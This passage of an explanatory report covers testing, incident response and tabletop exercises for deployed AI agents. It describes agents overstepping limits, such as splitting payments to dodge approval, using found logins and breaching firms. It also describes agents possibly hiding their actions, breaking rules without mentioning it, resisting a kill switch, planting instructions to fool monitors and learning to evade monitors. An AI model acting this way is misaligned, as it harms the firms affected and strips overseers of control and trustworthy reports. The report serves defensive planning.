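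Automated tests that check for a single correct output would mainly suit the fixed software around an agent, because few of the agent's own tasks have one. The queue for certification is the more relevant lesson. If one public office had to approve every agent, a shortage of reviewers could leave buyers choosing between old certified agents and new uncertified ones. Temporary certificates can help if buyers can see that the review was lighter.

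### ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. Each year its staff announce which attackers they will imitate, then use those attackers' techniques against the products of every vendor that signs up. They do this on MITRE's own test network, so no customer is at risk. MITRE (2025) chose Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking employees and exploiting cloud systems, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group.

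MITRE publishes what each product detected but doesn't rank the vendors. Shen (2024) points out in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* that MITRE doesn't interpret the results either. Because the data are public, Shen could independently analyse several years of results, including how well products connected the steps of an attack. Most buyers can't do this analysis, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* (2025) reports that many security staff struggle to understand the results.

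Vendors chose how to score their own results in MITRE's test. In 2023, Palo Alto Networks advertised the only perfect result, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also claimed 100%, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025). CrowdStrike and Microsoft had counted every attack step that their products detected, including those the products recorded without raising an alert.

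A product with a perfect detection rate can also be unpleasant to use. In the 2024 round, MITRE included more harmless activity, and some vendors responded with settings that raised alerts for all kinds of noise. MITRE's head of evaluations told CyberScoop that some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. A year later, Sophos again had a high detection rate, at 100%, but its product generated hundreds of alerts and blocked harmless activity in the test for false positives. Forrester notes that the console may hide some of those alerts from users.

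The number of participants fell by almost two-thirds in three years. Techzine gives these figures:

| Round | Participants | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | 19 | Below 50% for two-thirds of participants |
| 2025 | 11 | Almost 100% on average |

The attackers differ each year, so the averages don't measure progress. The 2025 figure is high partly because weaker participants had left, though some strong ones had left too. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025. Selvaraj (2025) explained in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that the company wanted to focus its resources on its own security programme and on new products. In September, SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks (2025) gave similar reasons for withdrawing.

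MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted that the test took a lot of staff time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), he added that MITRE may have made it too hard and had let its annual forum with vendors lapse. MITRE planned to revive the forum for 2026. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the evaluations "vendor theater". There may also be a simpler, commercial reason for withdrawing. Palo Alto Networks advertised its earlier 100% results when it announced its withdrawal, and a company with such results has little to gain from another round.

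Testers of agents could copy MITRE's shared attacker and public data. For example, every invoice agent could face the same fraudster, who sends the same false invoices and follow-up emails. The testers would have to repeat each attack many times. They would also have to set the agents' permissions beforehand and keep them fixed, because MITRE lets vendors adjust their products during the test, and under that rule a vendor could pass simply by removing its agent's ability to pay. The testers should also choose the headline figures. Publishing the rate of fraudulent payments next to the rate of wrongly refused invoices would make the results harder to game than publishing either rate alone.

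### Antivirus tests

The simplest shared test in computer security is the EICAR test file, a harmless 68-character text file named after the European antivirus research institute that published it. Antivirus vendors have agreed to detect it as if it were a virus, so anyone can check that a product is switched on and that its alerts reach the right person without handling real malware. The test doesn't measure how many real viruses the product would catch.

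An equivalent for agents would be useful, because several of the 2026 incidents involved alerts that nobody acted on. The harness would be a better target for the test than the model. A standard sentence hidden in an invoice might fool a model only some of the time, and developers would soon train their models to recognise it. Banks could instead reserve one account number that never receives money, and every harness could be required to block any payment to it, log the attempt and alert a person. The wholesaler could then trigger the alarm at any time and measure how long the vendor took to call.

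Comparing how well products catch real malware is harder, and has led to lawsuits. In 2017, CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, a testing company, to stop it from publishing a poor result. NSS Labs published it anyway, but in a settlement two years later it conceded that it had not configured the product properly and that the result was inaccurate. In 2018, members of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an existing joint body of vendors and testers, adopted a formal testing standard. A tester that follows it announces the test and its plan in advance, lets vendors comment on the configuration and dispute the results, and discloses who paid for the test. AMTSO then checks whether the tester followed the standard.

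NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors that same year, claiming they had conspired to boycott testers who did not adopt the standard. It later dropped the case, so no court decided whether the claim was true. The worry is still reasonable, because companies that sell the products help write the rules for testing them.

A vendor's right to check the configuration also suits agent tests, since the vendor is often the first to notice a mistake in its agent's harness settings. Advance notice is riskier with agents than with antivirus products, because a developer who knows the tasks can train the model on them.

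Testers also have to decide whether to publish failures. AV-Comparatives (2026), which tests antivirus software and certifies attack-detection tools, named the nine products that passed its test that year. They included one from Palo Alto Networks, which had left MITRE's evaluation months earlier. Vendors that fail receive private feedback. This privacy probably makes vendors more willing to take part, but buyers can't tell whether a missing product failed or never entered. Testers could publish the number of entrants without naming those that failed, so that buyers could see how hard the test was.

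### Names and scores for flaws

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue that gives each publicly known security flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2017-15361. Companies that use the same identifier know they are discussing the same flaw, even if their products have different names. MITRE runs the catalogue with US government money, and Techzine reports that it was in danger of closing in 2025.

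CVE-2017-15361 also shows that naming a flaw does not identify every product affected by it. The name refers to a flaw in Infineon chips that allowed attackers to recover private keys, and Estonia's identity cards used an affected chip. On 20 June 2017, all EU members received a memo that named two other products and the company that had assembled them, but not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's government learned only in early September that its own cards were affected, shortly before municipal elections with online voting. Janovsky and colleagues later searched for products whose certificates referred to the chips behind the two named products. They found more than a hundred, but the Estonian card was not among them, because it used a different chip with the same faulty software library.

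A public identifier for a fault in a model would help the wholesaler and its competitors discover that their odd payments had the same cause. But each of them would also need to know which model version its agents run on, and a company that buys a finished agent may never have been told. These identifiers would also be harder to assign than one for the Infineon flaw, which anyone with the right chip can reproduce. Two testers may disagree for weeks about whether a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs exists. Retraining might only make a fault rarer, so an entry should give the rate in each version instead of marking one as fixed.

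The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. A formula calculates the rating from the scorer's answers to a set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether a user has to do something first, and whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 196 people who use CVSS professionally inconsistently answered all three of these questions, even for common types of flaw. The study found that the inconsistencies had more to do with the scoring system than with the scorers' experience.

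These disagreements can change the result considerably. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw in a website over the internet without an account, with minor effects on the secrecy and accuracy of its data. If a scorer decides that a user has to click on something and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component, version 3.1 of the formula gives 5.4, a medium severity. A scorer who answers both questions the other way gets 7.2, which is high. A company that patches high-severity flaws first would fix the flaw sooner if it used the second score.

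Scorers would probably disagree even more about agents. For example, if hidden text in an invoice takes effect as soon as an agent opens it, scorers might disagree about whether the agent counts as the user who had to do something. The formula also has no term for how often a fault appears in an agent's runs.

CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score for its own systems, and that approach suits agents well. The developer could publish what a fault makes the model do and how often, and each deployer could work out the consequences from its agents' permissions. If an agent only drafts payments for a clerk to approve, the clerk may catch a misread total, but an agent that holds the payment credential will send the money without that check.

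## The response procedure that an exercise rehearses

When a fault reaches a deployer's agents, someone has to decide what to stop, what to keep as evidence and whom to call. The most detailed public procedure for this is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (16 October 2026). It has ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Its main audience is developers and testers, but the agencies say it may also apply to deployers.

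The practices build on SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to handling computer incidents, which first appeared in 2004. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the guide was meant to help organisations build an incident-response function, and that the third revision, from 2025, treats incident response as integral to an organisation's cybersecurity strategy. The guide covers incidents in which someone attacks a system or its information, whereas in a control incident the AI system itself causes the problem. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company, but the agencies also give examples with no break-in, such as an agent that moves machinery without permission or makes unauthorised payments.

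### Prepare

The invoice agent needs to reach a mailbox, an accounting system and a bank. Under practice 1, the wholesaler would put those three on an allowlist, send the agent's traffic through a monitored gateway and block everything else. It would also state the task's limits in the agent's instructions, confine messages between agents to the intended channels, and look for ways an agent could keep running unseen.

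Most of this is ordinary security advice, but it rests on a new assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A conventional payment program that lacks permission to open a file reports an error and stops, while an agent may look for another way to open it. The testers' own AI tools might do the same, so NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using AI systems to attack the controls only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

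The wholesaler should also decide some responses in advance and automate them. For example, any payment to an account outside the supplier register could freeze the agent's bank credential at once. If forty instances each make a payment every two minutes, about 200 more payments go through in the ten minutes a manager needs to approve a shutdown. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk.

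Under Practice 2, which concerns people, the agencies want operators to agree on what counts as an incident, score each incident's severity, and give outsiders a way to report one. They also call for drills and simulations of detection, response, recovery and reporting, so a team that rehearses only the shutdown has left out part of the procedure. The Vanguard USA adds that training runs, tests and deployments should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The wholesaler probably most needs to decide who can stop all payments at six in the morning without asking anyone.

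### Detect

The responder first has to decide whether something odd is worth acting on. According to the National Law Review, operators following practice 3 define the scope of each agent's actions and then monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. They also place canaries, which are files or credentials that no legitimate task requires. For example, the wholesaler could leave a fake payroll login on the server. If an agent or a person uses it, the responder knows they had no legitimate reason to, and doesn't have to judge whether a particular payment looks suspicious.

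Ordinary monitoring may miss the start of an agent incident. A mailbox log, for example, records that the agent opened an email, but not that a sentence in the email changed what the agent did next. Workshop participants therefore wanted what ExecutiveGov calls reasoning-layer telemetry, a record of activity inside the agent that network and identity tools don't capture. Such a record would have helped in many of this year's cases. But it is a poor basis for judging an agent's conduct, since the agents in AISI's tests often broke rules without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

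Under Practice 4, agents must not be able to reach the monitors or their logs, and operators should attack their own monitors to test them. If one language model monitors another's trajectories, the text may contain instructions aimed at the monitor, such as a line telling reviewers to mark the run as safe. The agencies want operators to treat the monitored output as a possible attack on the monitor. Virus scanners face a similar problem with malicious files, but written instructions can't persuade them to report a file as clean.

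### How serious it is

Responders next decide how much of the business to interrupt. The agencies ask operators for severity scores but list a scoring system as future work. So far they suggest two factors, the uninstructed actions themselves and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. The 2012 version of NIST's SP 800-61 had a simple scheme that rated an incident's effect on services and information and the difficulty of recovery. These ratings all measure damage, so an agent that evades a control without breaking anything scores close to zero.

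A deployer could score the conduct and the damage separately and respond to whichever level is higher. The following scale shows how that might work for the wholesaler.

| Level | What the agent did | What it affected | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broke a limit without working around a control | Only the wholesaler, easy to undo | Review the same day |
| 2 | Worked around a control | Someone outside, still possible to undo | Pause all invoice agents and call the duty manager |
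| 3 | Hid its actions, or carried on after an attempt to stop it | Someone outside, impossible to undo fully | Revoke every agent credential and call the bank and the vendor |

Suppose the agent has to pay €12,000 to each of six suppliers. To avoid the approval limit of €10,000, it splits each payment into two of €6,000. All six suppliers receive what they are owed, so the damage is at level 1. The agent has moved €72,000 without a manager's approval, which puts its conduct at level 2, and the wholesaler pauses the invoice agents.

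An hour later, the clerk notices that the agent entered "second delivery" as the reason for six of the twelve payments, although each supplier delivered only once. This could be concealment, which would raise the incident to level 3, or the agent may have misread the delivery notes. The trajectory might show which, but the vendor holds it. It seems sensible to assume level 3 until someone has read the trajectory, since revoking the credentials would cause only a day or so of late payments. A firm whose agents run a hospital's supply chain might reasonably decide otherwise.

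Two people may well score the same incident differently, as CVSS users do with software flaws, but a scale like this is better than one based on damage alone. On a damage scale, the scanning alert that OpenAI's responders received in June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, would have scored low.

### Respond

Practice 5, on evidence, and practice 6, on shutdown, can conflict. The agent can keep acting while a responder copies logs, but a hasty shutdown can destroy the environment needed to explain what happened. The best solution is to record everything while the agent runs, so that stopping it loses nothing essential. The National Law Review lists what operators should keep, to the extent that an investigation needs it: the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the environment, the network logs, and the actions and tool calls that the system rejected. Rejected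 calls are easy to overlook, but a record of repeated refused attempts to open a payroll file, for example, would help an investigator understand a later attempt.

Investigators of an ordinary intrusion can often repeat the attack on a copy of the machine. They learn much less from repeating an agent's run, because the agent may behave differently on the same input. If an agent does something on 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that 20 repeat runs won't show it and a 37% chance that 100 won't. A vendor's failure to reproduce an incident in 20 attempts is therefore very little evidence that it didn't happen, and investigators have to rely mostly on the original record.

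That record shouldn't depend on the agent's own account. The agencies want people to verify the key facts and models from outside the agent's family to cross-check them. A model from the same family may share the fault under investigation or be the next to show it. For the wholesaler, the bank's record of a payment is better evidence than the agent's explanation of it.

The agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents while investigators check whether those have also gone wrong. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should also have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering, even if no agent has visibly misbehaved. A monitor outage may be the first sign of an incident when the program is an agent, though it is usually a maintenance problem with conventional software.

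After stopping the process, responders have to revoke the agent's credentials, which may remain valid. These include credentials it was issued and any others it may have picked up. If all forty instances share one bank credential, revoking it also stops the other thirty-nine, which may be working properly. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote in TechRadar recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential, which would let the wholesaler stop one instance and tell from the bank's log which instance made a payment.

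Responders then have to search for what the agent left behind. He lists newly authorised apps, published software packages, code changes, automatic triggers and notes for other agents. At the wholesaler, the most urgent search is for payments the agent may have scheduled for next Tuesday, because the bank will send them even if the agent no longer exists.

### Recover

Before switching the agents back on, operators following practice 7 rebuild from known-good versions, repair any flaws the agent exploited, and check that the monitors, logs, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. According to the National Law Review, they should also verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the trajectory.

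A replay tests the controls against a fixed recording, so it works here even though the agent's behaviour isn't reproducible. It can show that the new rule blocks two payments of €6,000 to the same supplier on the same day, but not how the agent will respond to the rule. The agent might try three payments on three days. The wholesaler should therefore replay the incident and also run the agent on fresh invoices in a test account. If its vendor says the model is fixed, the wholesaler has to decide whether to believe it. The TechRadar piece advises deployers to treat such a statement as a first step and to review every permission before restarting.

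If the incident happened during training and developers penalise the model each time a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. Conventional incident response has no equivalent, since repairing a server doesn't make its later faults harder to detect.

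The last decision is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The agencies want someone to document the decision and the accepted risk, and to prepare an after-action report. For the wholesaler, that means a named person signs a statement such as "we have blocked split payments, but we don't know why the agent split them". An exercise that ends when the agents stop would not rehearse this decision.

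### Report

Under practice 8, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including systems used only to reach the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. Under practice 9, the agencies invite operators to send information about incidents and near misses to NIST's CAISSI and the NSA after making any legally required reports, emphasizing the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. Under practice 10, operators should inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

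The government's ordinary reporting channel doesn't quite fit these cases. CISA revised its online form in November so analysts can spot attacks from the same campaign. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), the form asks about malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats. An agent that uses its own valid credential to split payments is closest to an insider threat, though no employee has done anything wrong. If firms describe such cases differently, CISA will find it harder to see that one model caused them all.

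The legal duties come from several laws. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents once its rules for those systems apply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most capable models. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will set reporting deadlines for operators in sectors such as energy and finance when CISA's final rule takes effect. US-listed companies already have to disclose material cyber incidents to investors. If personal data leaks, the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also applies.

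| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (coming) | Provider of a high-risk system to the national regulator | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer to California's emergency office | 15 days; if life is in imminent danger, 24 hours to an authority such as the police | Discovery |
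| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developer to New York State | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
| CIRCIA (coming) | Critical infrastructure operator to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| US securities rules | Listed company to investors | 4 business days | The company decides that the incident is material |
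| GDPR | Whoever controls the data to the data-protection regulator | 72 hours (the European Commission proposed 96 in 2025) | Awareness of the breach |

In November, CISA was still encouraging critical infrastructure operators to report voluntarily. According to The Vanguard USA, Congress is considering more rules, including a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

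Few of these deadlines would apply to the wholesaler. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't cover a bad payment and may not cover a break-in that injures nobody. The wholesaler is most likely to face the GDPR deadline, for example if its agent emails one supplier's personal data to another.

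Every deadline in the table starts when someone becomes aware of an incident, so none of them would have shortened the months in which operators did not know what their agents had done. People can also disagree about what counts as awareness. The wholesaler might have become aware when the supplier in Turin rang, or only when the clerk confirmed that the payment was wrong. The players in an exercise should write down the time they would give a regulator, because they may well disagree about it even after going through the same events.

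### What deployers have to add

The October practices require more control than most deployers have. The wholesaler can't preserve the model's weights or compare versions from training, and it may never see the trajectory. It needs its own shorter procedure, based on what it does control.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025), which introduces an industry framework for AI incident response, classifies agents by how much they do alone. At one level, an agent observes independently but acts under human direction. At the next, it works independently but seeks approval for critical decisions, and at the highest it needs no supervision. The level affects the first step of a response. If a clerk approves every payment, the wholesaler can stop the damage by telling the clerk to approve nothing. If the agent pays by itself, someone has to revoke its credential, and the firm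 should know who that is. The coalition published version 1.0 of the full *AI Incident Response Framework* in October 2025, a year before the US practices.

Japan's AI Safety Institute uses observability and controllability as criteria in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026). These roughly mean whether an organisation can see what its AI system is doing and whether it can intervene. A wholesaler whose vendor hosts the agent may have very poor observability but fairly good control, because it can withdraw the bank credential. It should plan to stop the agent early and investigate afterwards. The institute addresses senior managers and policymakers as well as incident-response teams and does not present its approach as a list of best practices, so a deployer still has to turn it into steps.

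The six cyber agencies' advice to handle agent incidents within existing cybersecurity frameworks seems right for a small firm. The wholesaler has one duty manager and one list of phone numbers, and a separate plan for agents would probably go out of date. The wholesaler can keep its existing plan and add the agents' credentials, the vendor's emergency contact and a rule about scheduled payments.

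NIST has identified similar gaps. Its Internal Report 8621, published on 2 November, summarises the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted containment based on what an agent has permission to do, instead of which machine it runs on, and detailed records of every deployed model, agent, identity and outside dependency. They also asked for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, and for tabletop exercises on agent failures. The contract terms may matter most, since without them the wholesaler has no right to the trajectory when it needs it.

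The report's plans are broad and include few dates. NIST intends to update SP 800-61 for AI, and according to MeriTalk it may also extend SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover evidence from models. A new community of interest would exchange lessons and could hold tabletop exercises to find the most important gaps. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users for future work. Until NIST settles that division, each firm has to negotiate it with its vendor.

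### Whether the procedure leaves out the victims

Mitiga's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the October document neglects the organisations that agents harm. He says the only audience it names is organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of the victims he lists was doing either when it was hit. He overstates his case, since he himself quotes the line about deployers. The NSA (2026) also "strongly" encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices. The document also says that operators should notify affected parties, share transcripts with them and give them a way to report an incident.

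Victims appear in the response procedure mainly as people to whom an operator does things. A reporting channel helps a victim only if the victim knows whose agent it was, and Hugging Face did not know for a week. The four monitoring layers don't include identity systems or access tokens, where a victim would see the agent arrive. Under Practice 6, operators revoke the credentials they control, so the victim has to find and revoke the rest.

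Evidence is the most pressing of these problems. He puts the typical retention period for logs at 90 days. Services Australia heard from OpenAI after 84 days, which would have left six days to secure the earliest records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then logs kept for 90 days would have been gone for weeks. Keeping logs for a year would solve most of this, and even firms that run no agents have a reason to do it, though it would take more storage and reduce privacy.

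The criticism therefore applies more to what the document covers than to what it advises. A guide for laboratories can reasonably concentrate on them, since they caused most of the incidents it responds to. But victims also need a guide, and exercises based only on the October practices would train the operator but leave the supplier in Turin without a procedure to follow.

### Hostile input during an incident

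The agencies presumably left out actions caused by hostile input so that a count of control incidents would cover only agents that depart from their task on their own. A manipulated payment still meets the older definition of a cybersecurity incident, so SP 800-61r3 applies to it.

In the first hour, responders don't know the cause and rarely need to, since containment is the same whether or not hidden text in an invoice triggered the incident. The wholesaler needs to know the cause later, to decide what to repair and where to report. If an invoice did contain hidden text, the wholesaler has to look for the sender, warn other firms and perhaps go to the police. If not, the developer has to examine the model, and the wholesaler should report the incident through the agencies' voluntary channel for control incidents.

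The NSA, one of the authoring agencies, defines the term differently in its press release, describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside the user's intent. That description covers a payment caused by hidden text, which the formal definition excludes. It may not cover an agent that quietly disables its own monitor. Such an agent fits the formal definition, which doesn't require any outside effect.

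Some cases would be hard to classify even with a complete trajectory. Hidden text might tell the agent to send a file, and the agent, finding that it lacks access, might steal a colleague's password, which the attacker never asked it to do. Agents can also instruct each other. In AISI's July tests, later agents followed directions that an earlier one had posted online. If the earlier agent counts as an "adversarial source", the later ones were acting on its instructions and fall outside the definition, which the agencies are unlikely to have intended. Their footnote may allow such cases to be included, because it excludes hostile input only when it is the "primary cause" of an incident.

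A practical rule would be to record the cause as unknown at first, take the same containment steps in every case, and classify the incident only after someone has read the trajectory. Exercise organisers can test this by withholding the cause until the players have stopped the agent. If the players spend the first twenty minutes arguing about which plan applies, the firm should probably merge its plans.

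## Tabletop exercises for agent failures

A tabletop exercise is the easiest way to find out whether a firm would spend the first twenty minutes of an incident arguing, since the players only have to talk. Many firms have already held one on ransomware or stolen passwords. Few have updated their plans for AI incidents, as the lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) observed in *Thought for the week* three days after the October practices appeared.

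### Building the exercise

FEMA, the US emergency agency, publishes the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a method for exercises on any kind of disaster. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), better known as SP 800-84, is narrower and covers computer incidents.

Under both methods, planners choose the objectives before they write the story. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley quotes a security researcher who says that firms without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Under HSEEP, an objective should be specific, measurable and time-bound. In FEMA's example, city staff must send out a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. The wholesaler might choose "decide within 15 minutes of an outside complaint whether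 to stop the invoice agents, and name who will do it". "Be ready for an agent incident" would be useless because nobody could tell afterwards whether the players had met it.

The scenario then has to give the players a chance to meet the objectives. Grance and colleagues recommend keeping it short, because players tend to spend their time dissecting a long, detailed story. This is probably more likely with agents, since someone will insist that a model would never behave as the scenario describes. The facilitator can end that argument by showing a transcript of a model behaving that way.

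Next, the planners write a timed list of injects. Under HSEEP, each entry has a number, time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and the objective it serves. FEMA intends the full list for live exercises; for a tabletop, planners can use just a facilitator's guide and a set of questions. The list is still worth writing for an agent incident, because the right decision often depends on information the players only get later. Planners also prepare a few contingency injects in case the players don't take a step that the rest of the scenario depends on.

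The participants are the people with duties in the response plan. Grance and colleagues suggest that senior managers and operational staff practise separately at first and then together, in sessions of two to eight hours, after at least a month of planning. The wholesaler's response involves so few people that it could start with a joint session. It helps if the facilitator is not responsible for any of the decisions and tells everyone at the start that nobody will get into trouble for a wrong answer. At least one evaluator watches and takes notes.

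The evaluator needs a scoring guide before the exercise starts. Without one, they will mostly record the most entertaining moments. HSEEP bases the guide on targets that each state a task, its size and a time limit, such as "Cut off all forty agent instances within 15 minutes."

SP 800-84 covers only exercises within a single organisation. This is a poor fit for agents, because the wholesaler can't get its agents' trajectories or a corrected model without the developer. Under HSEEP, staff in a "simulation cell" play absent organisations. They can play an angry supplier well enough, but it would be much better to invite somebody from the developer's support desk than to simulate the developer.

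### A worked example

In this invented example, a wholesaler has forty invoice agents that run on an outside developer's model. The developer also hosts the agents, so it holds their trajectories. The six players are the accounts clerk, the duty manager, the IT lead, the finance director, the company lawyer and the managing director. A colleague plays everyone outside the firm.

Only the facilitator and evaluator know the cause. Ten days ago the developer updated the model, and since then an agent that can't find a delivery note will use any login it comes across. One agent found an old email with a login to a supplier's customer portal. It signed in, guessed the addresses of other documents, and left the login in a shared note for the other instances. Nobody at the wholesaler had changed anything or asked for this. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*,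 the US agencies give unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example of a control incident.

| Time | Inject | Decision it forces | Owner | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 07:50 | The agents have closed 14 invoices that had waited weeks for a delivery note. | Look into it, or just be pleased? | Accounts clerk | Whether anyone asks where the notes came from |
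| 08:30 | The supplier in Turin rings. A login issued to the wholesaler has opened 600 documents on her portal, many of them about other customers. | Stop the agents before anyone knows the cause? | Duty manager | Who decides, and what the players want to know first |
| 08:50 | The duty manager has pressed "pause" in the developer's control panel. The supplier says the requests are still arriving. | Which credentials to revoke? | IT lead | Whether the players can list the credentials and say who can revoke each one |
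| 09:20 | Revoking the agents' bank credential has also stopped payroll, which uses the same one. The bank needs the payroll file by noon to pay 180 people tomorrow. | Restore the credential, send the file another way, or pay late? | Finance director | Whether anyone knows another way, and who decides if the director is on a plane |
| 10:30 | The agents first used the login nine days ago. The developer deletes trajectories after seven days, and its lawyers need until Monday to release the rest. | What to demand now, and what to save in-house? | IT lead, with the lawyer | Which records the players ask for, and whether they ask the developer to stop deleting |
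| 13:00 | A competitor rings. Its agents run on the same model and have done the same to another supplier. | What to tell a competitor, and what to ask of the developer? | Managing director | Whether the players change their minds about the cause |
| 16:00 | The supplier finds private customers' names and home addresses among the documents. | Who must report this, and by when? | Lawyer | The time at which each player thinks the clock started |
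| Friday 10:00 | The developer says it has fixed the model. The wholesaler has 230 unpaid invoices, and two suppliers threaten to stop deliveries. | Restart the agents? | Managing director | What evidence the players want first, and who signs |

At about 20 minutes an inject, this takes a little under three hours.

The first inject contains good news, which people rarely investigate. In the incidents of 2026, operators lost far more time before they recognised a problem than after. If none of the six participants asks about the delivery notes, the evaluator records this and the facilitator moves on. The finding would be that the firm relies on its suppliers to notice problems.

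At 08:50 the players have to consider the portal login, which isn't theirs and which only the supplier can cancel. They can revoke the agents' access to the mailbox, the accounts and the bank themselves, but they have to tell the supplier which login the agents used, and so admit that the agents are theirs. A stop button that fails is also plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that paused its testing after a "kill switch" did not stop an agent.

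Some players will leave the bank credential alone because the agents are misusing a portal but have not stolen money. The payroll inject would then make no sense, so the facilitator has a contingency inject ready in which the agents have scheduled payment of the 14 invoices for 09:15, based on documents they had no right to open.

The payroll problem has no perfect answer. Restoring the credential would get people paid but also give the agents access to the bank again while requests are still reaching Turin. Uploading the payroll file by hand is clearly better if the bank allows it and someone in the room has done it before. The evaluator shouldn't give credit for "we would call the bank" unless a player knows whom to call and what to ask for.

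For the 10:30 inject, the evaluator can use a checklist. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* names six kinds of evidence that responders need from an agent:

- the prompt and its context
- the tools the agent had
- a log of its actions and decisions
- a record of who gave it which authority
- its outputs and where they went
- a snapshot of its configuration

The wholesaler can secure some of the records itself, from its mail and bank logs and its own record of the agents' permissions. The developer holds the rest, but has already deleted those from the first two days. By Monday it will have deleted another four days' worth, unless someone has asked it in writing to stop.

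The call from the competitor should lead the players to suspect the model, since two firms have had the same fault in the same week. Until then they may have blamed a careless instruction or a fraudster. The players should then press the developer to warn its other customers, who may not know about the fault. They also have to decide how much to tell the competitor. The technical facts seem safe to share without naming the supplier, though a cautious lawyer may prefer to share nothing.

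At 16:00 the facilitator asks each player to write down, without talking, when the firm became aware of a personal data breach. Some will write 08:30 and others 16:00. Either way, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline falls on Sunday, when the lawyer may not be at work. The players may also disagree about whether the wholesaler, the supplier or both must report the breach. It's better to ask a specialist that legal question before an incident than during one.

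### Scoring it and writing it up

Nobody actually cuts off the forty instances in a tabletop exercise, so the evaluator can't time it and has to score what the players know. For each inject, the wholesaler could award two points if the players name the right steps, the person who can carry out each one and a stand-in, one point if they name only the steps, and none otherwise. The total, out of 16, isn't enough by itself, because a firm could score 14 and have no idea how to stop its agents.

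The players discuss what went well and badly as soon as the exercise ends, while they still remember it. The evaluator then drafts the after-action report. Under HSEEP, each observation has a plain statement of the issue, a short analysis and the likely consequence. One from this exercise might read: "No player knew that payroll shares the agents' bank credential. The consultant who installed the agents reused an existing credential, and the firm keeps no list. In a real incident, the duty manager would have stopped payroll without realising it."

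The evaluator traced the payroll failure to the missing list by asking "why" several times. The shared credential explains the failure, but if the firm only gave payroll its own credential, it still wouldn't know which other credentials it shares.

At a final meeting, the participants agree on corrective actions. These work better when they describe a state that somebody can check, such as "By 15 December payroll has its own bank credential, and the IT lead has shown that payroll still runs after the agents' credential is revoked." FEMA's example of a good corrective action is a seminar to clear up confusion between the organisations responding to a chemical spill, which is weaker because people can attend a seminar and stay confused.

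The findings of an exercise shouldn't include events that the planners made up. The facilitator invented the failed pause, so it isn't evidence that the real pause button fails. If the players didn't know whether the button works, that is a finding, and someone should test it.

### The tabletops held so far

In 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise took place at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 experts from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services and from agencies including the FBI and the NSA. They practised sharing information and coordinating across organisations as they worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. A participant from Palo Alto Networks described the scenario as the compromise of a critical AI system.

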